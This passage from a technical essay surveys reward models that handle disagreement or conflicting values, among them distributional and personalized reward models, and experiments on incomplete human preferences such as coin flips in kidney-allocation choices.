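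The first term is higher when z helps predict the person's choices. The second measures how far q is from a fixed distribution p, so the encoder learns to move z only when doing so improves the predictions enough. The system adapts to a new user by inferring z from their answers to a few questions, without retraining the reward model.

Scores for different values of z can have very different scales, which makes it hard to train one system for everyone. In their robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with a Borda score for people of type z, which is the average chance that such a person would prefer that outcome to others.

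Poddar and colleagues simulated users because, they said, large datasets of choices by people with diverse preferences did not yet exist. In one of their two language tests, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. The other test used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with separate ratings for several attributes. One user always chose the more helpful response, and the other always chose the more honest one. A harder version had four users, each choosing by a different attribute.

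| Test, with GPT-2 | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

A single run with the larger Llama 2 gave similar figures for two users, 47.2% and 76.4%. The pooled model had little chance of doing well on this test because Poddar and colleagues had removed comparisons on which the users agreed or were undecided, so any response that suited one user was wrong for the other. This filtering also removed the cases most like the torn annotator's.

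Their test with noisy answers suggests that the encoder would learn nothing about a person who sided with helpfulness half the time and honesty the other half. They reversed some of the answers that the encoder used to infer z. The method still beat the earlier approaches when a quarter of the answers were reversed, but did no better than the pooled model when half were. When two users always disagree, reversing one user's answer gives the other's, so this person would look just like a user with half her answers reversed. She would therefore get roughly the pooled scores.

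If she always sided with honesty on Monday and kindness on Tuesday, the encoder could detect a pattern within each day. But it would need to treat the two days as separate users, and someone would have to know where to divide her record.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues made no attempt to identify types. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible scores. In the simpler version, this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

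P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If the means differ by 1, the predicted chance of choosing A is about 98% when the square root in the formula equals 0.5 and about 69% when it equals 2. Training fits both the means and the standard deviations to the recorded choices.

A more flexible version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so a distribution can have two peaks. To predict how likely someone is to choose A over B, it adds the probabilities of every combination in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

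In a simulation, a hidden coin toss affected the value of only some options, and the method correctly gave those options wider distributions. But a distribution does not show which score belongs to which person. When Poddar and colleagues ran this method on their two UltraFeedback users, it predicted 49.6% of choices, no better than pooling.

### When the hidden factor is a value

The main experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and honest, and other pairs by which was less harmful. In the combined data, the hidden factor is which value the annotators were judging by, not who they were.

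At first, the reward models could predict this factor from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to elicit bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human annotators' labels only 63% of the time when both used the same standard, so some of the conflict in the combined data may come from differences between GPT-3.5 and people.

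The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. They also checked how often each model agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
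|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by mean score, the distributional models put the harmful response first more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution, a pessimistic score. Instructions for a crime are good by one standard and bad by the other, so they tend to get a wide distribution with a low 1st percentile. With this ranking, the ten-score model put the harmful response first in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model.

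The method could also detect that the data mixed two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the bell-curve model, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness data, 0.77 with harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. A developer with only the combined data would find 0.53 hard to interpret, because the share also differed between the two single-standard datasets.

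This experiment partly counters the objection that such models cover only differences between people. The mathematics would have been the same if one person had supplied all the labels, judging sometimes by helpfulness and sometimes by harmlessness. The helpful and honest "users" in Poddar and colleagues' work also represented values rather than individual people. So these methods can capture a conflict between values, provided that different choices reflect different values.

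No annotator in the experiment had to resolve a conflict between values. The instructions told each one which value to judge by, and the conflict appeared only when the researchers combined the answers. But an annotator torn between honesty and kindness has to say which response is better when both values count. She may consider both every time and still have no answer, in which case there is no hidden switch between values for a model to find.

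### What a wide distribution leaves out

Any kind of hidden context can produce a wide distribution, so a developer cannot tell from the width alone whether people disagree or one person's values conflict, or which values are in conflict. The developer would have to read the responses with wide distributions and work out the reason, which is one of the uses of the distributions that Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend.

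The distributions also lose the connection between a person's scores for different responses. Under the torn annotator's two weightings, A scores 4.4 or 5.6, B scores 5.6 or 4.4, and the slightly improved response A+ scores 4.6 or 5.9. A and B have identical distributions, and the method draws each response's score independently, so it gives A+ the same 75% chance of beating either one. In fact, A+ is better than A under both weightings but better than B under only one, and the small-improvement test relies on this difference.

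Other distributions cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose B also has a slightly improved version, B+. The annotator always chooses A+ over A and B+ over B, but splits her choices evenly between any version of A and any version of B. If scores are drawn independently, A+ can always beat A only if all its possible scores are above all of A's. The same goes for B+ and B. But then either A+ always beats B or B+ always beats A, which contradicts the even splits. The same problem affects Nora and Omar, whose scores match those from the annotator's two weightings.

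Ranking responses by the 1st percentile also assumes that conflict is a reason to avoid a response. That assumption makes sense when the response gives instructions for a crime. In the patient's case, if the distributions reflected separate judgments of honesty and kindness, the vague response C would beat A and B for the same reason it won under the worst-off rule.

### Variance-aware and pairwise-calibrated models

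Research in 2025 and 2026 made more use of real disagreement between people. Several public datasets now include votes from more than one person on each comparison, so researchers can train on the split in votes, such as 60 to 40, without simulating groups with different preferences.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in the bell-curve model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, because the twos cancel in the formula. Choices alone therefore cannot determine a distribution's absolute width.

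They solve this by adding two labels for each response, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of being above the low one and a 16% chance of being above the high one. Only a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 fits both figures. If the chances were 69% and 31%, the standard deviation would be about 2.

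In tests with a small Llama 3 model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the bell-curve model without these labels scored 78.7% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, slightly below the 79.4% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Adding the labels raised accuracy to between 79.9% and 83.8%. On the MultiPref dataset, one version with labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, against 73.2% for the bell-curve model without them and 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, that version scored 58.2%, between the 57.7% of the bell-curve model without labels and the 59.3% of the Bradley-Terry model.

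Other AI models, not people, produced the extra labels. The labels may have improved accuracy simply by adding those models' knowledge of what makes a good response. One AI judge's rating of a response is also no evidence of how much people disagree about it. The labels give the widths a fixed scale, but they don't make the widths a measure of disagreement between people or conflict within one person.

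*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) returns to using several reward functions, without trying to identify who belongs to which group. Each function has a weight, and for every pair A and B, the weighted share of functions that prefer A to B must match the share of annotators who do. An ensemble, or set of functions, that meets this requirement is "pairwise calibrated".

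Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close. They build theirs one function at a time, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

The experiments used four datasets, three of which had human votes, with an average of about four to eight annotators per comparison. Ensembles of two to four reward functions matched the vote shares better than any single function that always sides with the majority. This is a weak baseline because it treats a 60–40 split as unanimous. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%, so the result does not show that an ensemble is better calibrated than a single Bradley-Terry model.

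An ensemble keeps the connection between responses that independent distributions lose. One function can rank the responses A+, A, B+, B, while another ranks them B+, B, A+, A. With equal weights, A+ always beats A, B+ always beats B, and every other pair splits evenly. The torn annotator's set of weightings has the same structure, except that the ensemble's weights have to match how often people choose each response.

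An ensemble can match the split on every pair of responses and still not represent everyone, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-response example, the groups of 60, 30 and 10 produced splits of 60–40, 60–40 and 90–10. An ensemble could match all three by putting half its weight on the ranking blunt, gentle, evasive; a tenth on blunt, evasive, gentle; and the rest on gentle, evasive, blunt. No function would then rank the evasive response first, although ten people did. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove functions with unusually high disagreement with only a limited loss of calibration. This may keep out extreme views, but it could also exclude a minority with a reasonable claim to be heard.

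Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator strictly prefers one of any two responses and that no reward function produces a tie, so their method cannot represent a torn annotator who has no preference between the two. If the blunt and comforting responses are each chosen half the time, a calibrated ensemble must put half its weight on reward functions that score the blunt one higher and half on functions that score the comforting one higher, even if every choice came from a single annotator with no preference.

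## Experiments with reward models fitted to individual people

A company that records who made each choice can fit a separate reward model to every person instead of sorting annotators into groups. But most people will make only a few comparisons, so most personalized reward models learn as much as possible from everyone's choices together and leave only a few numbers to fit for each person.

### Shared reward functions and personal weights

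Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simple version of this design, which they call low-rank reward modeling. Their model gives each response several scores instead of one. The functions that produce these scores, V, are the same for everyone. Each person n has her own weights, w_n, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. Her reward for a response is the weighted sum

r_n = w_n · V.

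"Low-rank" refers to the assumption that a few shared functions are enough to describe everyone's preferences. Training fits the functions and the weights together, using the Bradley-Terry formula. When a new user arrives, developers keep V fixed and look for the weights w that minimize

−Σ log σ(w · (V(chosen) − V(rejected))),

where the sum runs over the new user's choices. This is a form of logistic regression, which Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, also uses to add new people to a system of this kind.

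Suppose there are two shared functions, honesty and kindness, and a new user compares four pairs. In each pair, one response is 2 points more honest and the other is 2 points kinder. If her weight is w on honesty and 1 − w on kindness, the more honest response leads by 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. If she picks the more honest response in three of the four pairs, the best fit makes σ(4w − 2) equal to 0.75, so w is about 0.77. If she picks it twice, w is 0.5, and if she picks it every time, w is 1 and kindness gets no weight. With so little data, a single choice can change the fitted weight by more than 0.25.

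A real system learns the shared functions from data, and none of them will necessarily match a value that people would recognize, such as honesty or kindness.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents people and responses as points in the same mathematical space. Each person has an ideal point and tends to choose whichever response is closer to it. That ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that everyone shares, so a new user again needs only a few weights. An ideal point can easily represent someone who likes a moderate amount of detail, whereas a positive weight on a "detail" score would always favor more.

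### Predicting the choices of new users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose choices they had not used to train the shared functions. They measured accuracy as the share of further choices in which the model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

| Data | New users | Choices used to fit each new user | One model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 1,000, simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
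| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising, because each simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, the advantage shrank from about 6 points to about 2 when the training data contained 150 choices from each original annotator instead of 100.

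PRISM is a more demanding test, with conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on this dataset in *One Adapts to Any* and did not find the 10-point gain from about four choices per person. LoRe predicted 63.1% of new users' choices, while a single model for everyone predicted 64.2%. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe was ahead by less than a point. Both teams averaged their results over 20 random divisions of the users, so an unlucky split probably doesn't explain why their results differ.

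Cai and colleagues' own method trains the starting weights so that a small adjustment is enough to suit most new users. Built on the same underlying reward model, it reached 64.9% on PRISM, 0.7 points better than no personalization.

The gains may be small because a few choices reveal little about a person, or because the people in these datasets do not differ much. Chen and colleagues suspect that data collection hides differences, since annotators often have to follow strict rules about what counts as a good response. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images, annotators disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one of them judged. For the Reddit summaries, the project kept only labelers who agreed well enough with its researchers. PAL's accuracy on a version of that dataset was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.5% with ten.

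PAL did much better when Chen and colleagues created the differences between users themselves. They added color filters to the Pick-a-Pic images and simulated two groups of users with different favorite colors. In one version of this test, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, while a single model predicted 75.4%. The test shows that personalization can find large differences between users, but it provides little evidence of how much real users differ.

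Average accuracy can also hide people whom the model serves badly. Even with Cai and colleagues' method, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users was only 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance explains some of this low score, because each person had only a few test conversations and the researchers picked out the lowest results afterward. Some people in this tenth may also have unusual preferences.

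A torn annotator who picks at random could end up there too, since no model can predict her choices better than chance. During training, Cai and colleagues give extra weight to people whose choices the model predicts poorly, whom they describe as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". This helps with someone whose values are unusual but stable, but with an annotator who picks at random, it pushes the model harder to fit a preference that she doesn't have.

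### Learning from examples in the prompt

Another approach is in-context learning. Developers include some of a person's earlier choices in the reward model's input and train the model to predict her next choice from them, so they don't have to fit it separately to each user.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models' predictions depend on what the person chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, which reversed each user's preferences, but only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed. The examples did have some effect, because including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. On new comparisons, however, the same kind of model scored 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as identifying users by their earlier questions.

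Their own method adjusts a small part of the model after each example, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions. Accuracy was between 61% and 75% on three tests with simulated users, compared with 51% to 60% when the examples were placed in the prompt. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning scored only about 50% on the two-user UltraFeedback test, far below the 75% they had reported with a different language model.

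Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the method in which reversing a choice exactly reverses the resulting adjustment. If the torn annotator picks the blunt response one day and the comforting one the next, the two adjustments cancel, and the model scores responses as if she had made neither choice.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add the time that a person takes to choose. They assume that evidence for one response or the other builds up in her mind until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. Coding a choice of one response as +1 and the other as −1, they derive

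difference in reward = average choice / (2 × average response time).

The researchers tested this on data from 42 people, each of whom had made between 60 and 200 choices between gambles that paid out in snacks or other foods. They set some participants aside as new users and gave the model 16 example choices. It predicted 63.1% of the new users' other choices without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%.

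Sun and colleagues also claim that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to new people, but their proof covers only a simplified model that has to convert a summary of the person's choices into a prediction by one fixed linear rule. If the Bradley-Terry formula is correct, logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied choices. Response times are still useful, because few people will make that many choices.

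Someone who is torn between two responses is likely to take longer to choose, but the formula turns a long response time into a small difference in reward. In Sun and colleagues' units, a choice between two equally good responses takes 0.25 on average, and a choice in which one response scores 0.25 higher takes 0.249. A model that relies on this formula would treat the torn annotator's long pauses as evidence that she finds the two responses about equally good.

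### Following a description of someone's values

A user could also describe her values in words. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can follow such a description. The study took 18 sets of values from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, such as a preference for short and warm responses. This gave 288 simulated users and 165,888 comparisons between responses written by GPT-4o. The six models tested included specialized reward models and general language models used as judges.

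The best model agreed with the simulated users 42% of the time when given no information about them, about 75% of the time when given their full profiles, and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant parts. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could pick the right response from the relevant information. Still, the lower accuracy with full profiles suggests that the models had trouble identifying the few relevant statements in a profile of roughly 200 about values and four about style.

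Some comparisons set a user's values against her preferred style. For example, a religious user who prefers a warm tone might have to choose between a cold response that supports her beliefs and a warm but secular one. When the instructions did not say whether values or style should come first, all six models favored style, by an average of about 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the unequal length of those two parts in other profiles does not explain the result.

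A real person with such a profile might have a clear priority or might be torn, and the profile doesn't show which. The benchmark still counts the response that matches her values as correct. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume one response is clearly preferable, although people's preferences depend on context and can conflict with their stated values.

### Asking people for their reasons

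A written profile is fixed before the model sees it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead had a language model, GPT-3.5, talk with people about their judgments. They argue that in unfamiliar situations people often don't have a preference waiting to be recorded, but form one by thinking about it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The participant sees varied examples of an AI agent's behavior, and says whether each one fits a value such as respect, and why.
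2. The language model suggests which features she seems to be judging by, and others that she might consider. She responds, and can go back and revise her judgments.
3. The model looks for a new example that it is unsure about and asks her to judge and explain it.
4. The transcript of the conversation becomes part of the model's input when it judges further examples.

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a blue agent collect apples on a small grid and judged whether it was being respectful. The grid was divided into four orchards, three of which belonged to other agents. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it could not avoid harming someone. After the conversation, each participant labeled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the models.

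| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.)

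Reflection improved accuracy in both studies, although the second was so small that the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The conversations needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but they averaged about 16 and 18 minutes, longer than participants took to label all 50 scenarios. For the self-driving car, a simple neural network trained on 30 labels gave better predictions and took less of people's time.

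The pooled network's failure in the first study reflects how differently people understood respect. Participants used 12 features in total, such as whether the blue agent stayed in its own orchard. One person relied on that feature alone, while three others used seven each. Most people combined features through conditions and priorities. For instance, someone might object to the blue agent entering another orchard unless it was there to remove garbage. A participant can state such a rule directly in a transcript, but a set of weights can express it only if the shared functions include it.

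But the reward may not preserve the reasons a person gives in the transcript. The final reward is 1 if the model classifies the behavior as fitting the value and 0 otherwise. If a participant explained that an action was respectful toward one agent and disrespectful toward another, the model would still have to output a single label. The model also produces an uncertainty estimate, but this doesn't distinguish the model's lack of information from the participant's mixed feelings, and the final reward leaves it out.

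Blair and colleagues tested whether the model's verdicts matched people's labels, but not whether the verdicts depended on people's reasons. A version of Wang and colleagues' reversal test could check this by changing the reasons in a transcript and seeing whether the verdicts change. For now, the results support only the claim that reflection improves predictions of a person's verdicts.

Even that improvement may come partly from the conversation changing people's judgments, rather than entirely from understanding them better. Participants labeled the scenarios after the conversation, and several had revised their idea of respect in response to the model's suggestions, which may have brought their judgments closer to the features already in those suggestions. Some judgments may also have had no stated reasons to capture. One participant in the self-driving car study said they had decided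 several difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes".

### One complete ranking for each person

If Nora favors kindness and Omar favors honesty, a personalized reward model can give each of them the response they prefer. But in LoRe, PAL and the in-context methods, each person's model still assigns every response a single number, which assumes that the person's preferences are complete. Blair and colleagues' verdicts rely on the same assumption in a cruder form, because any two responses with the same verdict count as equal.

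If LoRe fits the torn annotator with weights of 0.5 on honesty and 0.5 on kindness, her scores are the averages from the earlier example, where the slightly improved blunt response leads the comforting one by 0.25. LoRe therefore predicts that she will choose the blunt one with probability σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56. Since she cannot rank the two, this represents a preferential gap as a weak preference. PAL does the same with distances. When two responses are about equally far from someone's ideal point, Chen and colleagues take them to be "equally good or bad" for her. Freedman explains the standard view that people are more likely to make mistakes when two scores are close, which implies that the annotator has a correct answer and sometimes fails to choose it.

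Choice data would reveal the error slowly. If she actually picks each response half the time, reliably distinguishing that 50% from the predicted 56% would take roughly 500 choices of this kind. Even then, the developer could only make the scores equal, which would be a different error.

A defender of personalization can reply that a weak preference is often good enough for choosing one response for one user, because the chatbot has to say something and the annotator would accept either response. But a weak preference does not help the chatbot decide when to ask the user what she wants, or when to tell her that the choice is hard.

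The model can also predict a clear preference between two responses that the annotator cannot rank. If she regards any weight on honesty from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable, she may be unable to rank two responses even when their scores under equal weights differ by almost 1.5. The model would then predict that she will choose the higher-scoring one about 82% of the time. A developer who asked users for guidance only when the model predicted a close choice would miss this case.

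The defender can also point out that weights can vary by situation. A person might give honesty a weight of 0.8 when she asks about a medical treatment and 0.3 when she shows someone a poem. One version of PAL already lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. This could explain many choices that look inconsistent under fixed weights, and the conditional rules of Blair and colleagues' participants suggest that people do judge in this way. But the model still has one ideal point and one ranking for any one prompt, so this does not resolve the torn annotator's difficulty, which concerns a single patient asking a single question.

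Treating a score gap as a weak preference matters more when a system combines several people's rankings. Freedman proposes a jury of personalized reward models, in which each model ranks the candidate responses and a voting rule picks the winner. If the rule uses only rankings, it ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose two people are torn between a blunt response and a comforting one, and their models score the blunt one 0.25 higher. A third person firmly prefers the comforting response. The blunt response wins by two votes to one, although the only person with a preference favored the comforting one.

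## Laboratory and survey experiments on people facing hard choices

Assuming that every person has a complete ranking does little harm if people nearly always have one. To test this, experimenters have looked for behavior that a complete ranking should not produce. They have counted choices that form a cycle, let people leave a decision to chance or answer that they don't know, and repeated questions on later days.

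### Cycles among marriage partners

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each was best in one respect, second in another and worst in the third. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, picking the first partner over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

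No single score per partner can match cyclic choices, but a cycle doesn't mean that the student lacked a preference between any two partners. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* follows May in explaining cycles by a rule of preferring whichever option wins on most criteria. A student who uses this rule has a definite preference in every pair. All 17 cycles ran in the direction the rule predicts. If torn students had tossed coins, cycles in the opposite direction should have been just as common.

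May's design cannot rule out wavering, though, because the students answered each question only once. Suppose a student's ranking is consistent at any given moment, but she is equally likely to judge by intelligence, looks or wealth each time she answers. She will then make each of the three choices in May's cycle two-thirds of the time. Her answers will form that cycle in 8 cases out of 27, or about 30%, and the opposite cycle in only one.

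*Transitivity of preferences* reexamines more than 20 studies of people and animals and makes a similar point about repeated choices. Someone can choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X most of the time without ever having a circular preference. It found no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He returned to May's subject and had people choose repeatedly between potential partners. Models that assume transitive preferences fitted the choices better than models that allow cycles. This result is evidence against circular preferences but not against gaps, because people with gaps can also have transitive preferences.

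### Leaving the choice to chance

Leaving a decision to chance is better evidence of a gap in someone's preferences if they still do it after one option improves. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, studied choices between a risky bet, with a known chance of winning, and an ambiguous bet, with an unknown one. People could also have the bet picked at random. Suppose someone does this when the risky bet has a 40% chance of winning, and again when it has a 45% chance. The second choice is a small-improvement test, and randomizing again suggests that they were not indifferent the first time.

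The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), reports that about half the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In such models, a person considers several probabilities reasonable and, roughly, prefers one bet to another only if it does better under all of them. Mistakes and distorted perceptions of probability did not explain the pattern, nor did "intransitive indifference", which can arise when each improvement is too small to notice.

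The remaining alternative explanation is a taste for randomizing. Some people may enjoy a gamble, and others may mix the two bets to reduce their exposure to the unknown chance. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, read Cettolin and Riedl's results as showing that some people randomize because of gaps in their preferences and others because they have a taste for it. The gaps in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment also seem to come from doubt about probabilities, whereas an annotator torn between two responses knows what each one contains.

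The share of people who appear to have gaps in their preferences depends heavily on how experimenters look for them. Nielsen and Rigotti review experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of participants used an "I do not know" option, aware that the experimenter would then choose for them. In a 2015 experiment, 87% of participants marked themselves as unsure somewhere on a list of prices, although they still had to name the price at which they would switch.

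### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted people to be able to say "I don't know" without having a random device choose for them. They recruited 639 Americans online, paid each $5 and gave each a one-in-ten chance of a bonus. Participants made 50 comparisons between gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. In each comparison, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

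For bonuses based on these answers, the researchers estimated each person's preferences, leaving out "don't know" answers. They then used the estimate to choose a gamble in a comparison the person had never seen, and paid out that gamble. So people had a reason to state clear preferences and no reason to guess when they had none, if they trusted the method after reading only a short description of it.

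Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know. They gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, even though the researchers had picked many of the gambles to make gaps likely. Participants who gave it at least once did so 3.3 times on average.

Participants distinguished "don't know" from "the same". When both options were the same gamble, 93% ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to say "don't know" when the payoffs were very different and "the same" when they were similar. This partly answers Kangyu Wang's doubt that ordinary respondents can tell a gap from indifference, though two identical gambles are about the easiest case of indifference to recognize.

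The researchers also examined cases where someone didn't know how to rank a gamble against a reference gamble, but had a strict preference once a better-paying gamble replaced the first. In 87% of these cases, the person preferred the better-paying gamble to the reference. The figure was 89% when the person had ranked the original two gambles equally, so this check does not separate gaps from ties. A full small-improvement test would count how often people still didn't know after the improvement.

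Doubt about the word of the day explains little of why people reported a gap. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported one, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. But in another version, which replaced some payoffs with symbols and sums, 76% said "don't know" at least once. A "don't know" can therefore come from missing information or unfinished arithmetic. Someone with a settled attitude to risk could also say it because they haven't worked out which gamble suits that attitude.

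The same people also made all the comparisons with only two answers available. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble. Nearly everyone did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If these reversals are counted, 98% of participants would have incomplete preferences.

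That figure is too generous. If people slipped at random in just 5% of 45 comparisons, about 90% of them would have at least one reversal. Slips were probably more common than that, since when one gamble paid more in both cases, participants failed to prefer it 11% of the time. The stronger evidence is that reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people said "don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. Those comparisons were hard for some reason, but the same correlation could arise if the two gambles were nearly equal.

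### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney is closer to the torn annotator's problem than choosing between gambles, which tests attitudes to risk more than conflicts between values. One patient may have more children to support, while the other may be younger. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 such choices between hypothetical patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to pick a patient.

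| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Had to pick | 83% | 17% | |

If people who wanted to flip a coin had picked at random when they had to choose, the more popular patients would have received about 77% of the forced choices, but they received 83%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient. Saravanan and colleagues assume 50% in their formula for forced choices, so a developer who relied on that assumption would have overestimated how strongly people in this experiment favored the more popular patients.

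People may choose to flip a coin even when they aren't torn between values. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who could receive a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Nothing counts in favor of the heavier drinker, so these participants were not torn between criteria. They may have thought that one drink a week should not decide who gets the kidney, or that both patients deserved an equal chance. Someone with the second reason has a clear preference for the coin, based on fairness between the patients.

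In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested five explanations of when people flip. Each participant made 40 choices, and the researchers fitted every model to half of them. Four of the models give each patient a single value u, based on a weighted sum of the patient's features, while the conflict model compares the patients feature by feature. Each model then gives a score S to each of the three possible answers:

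P(answer) = e^(S of that answer) / (sum of e^S over all three answers).

In the small-difference model, the score for choosing patient A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for a coin flip is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a person flips the coin about 45% of the time when the patients have equal value. If A's value is higher by 1, the person flips 35% of the time and picks A 57% of the time. The other models change the scores so that flips are likely under different conditions.

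The table covers the 106 people who flipped at least once. Its last column gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answers it had not seen, for the median participant. (The average is geometric, and guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%.)

| Model | When people tend to flip | Best fit for | Probability of actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients have similar value | 29 people | 43% |
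| Large difference | The patients have very different value | 11 | 41% |
| Both low | Neither patient has a high value | 8 | 41% |
| Both high | Both patients have a high value | 22 | 44% |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard choice model | No special condition | 5 | 41% |
| Fixed rate of flips | Regardless of the patients | 1 | 33% |
| Neural network | Whatever it learns from the data | 30 | 32% |

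No single explanation was best. The small-difference model fits indifference better than it fits a gap, although McElfresh and colleagues link it to "parity", by which they mean near-equality rather than Chang's fourth relation. Many people flipped a coin when both patients seemed deserving, perhaps either because turning one down was painful or because they believed both had a claim.

The conflict model was not the best fit for anyone, but this is weak evidence against gaps. The model predicts that people will flip a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, apart from a small tolerance. Someone with a range of permissible weightings would have far fewer gaps. For example, the torn annotator easily ranks a frank response above a curt, evasive one that is very slightly kinder. McElfresh and colleagues did not test a model of this kind.

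They also modeled a whole group in two ways, as a single indecisive decision-maker and as a mixture of two types. For 20 people whose other choices were used to fit the models, one "both high" model predicted answers exactly as well as the best mixture. So even when people can decline to pick, we can't tell from a good fit whether the choices came from one conflicted person or from several people who differ.

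### The same kidney case on another day

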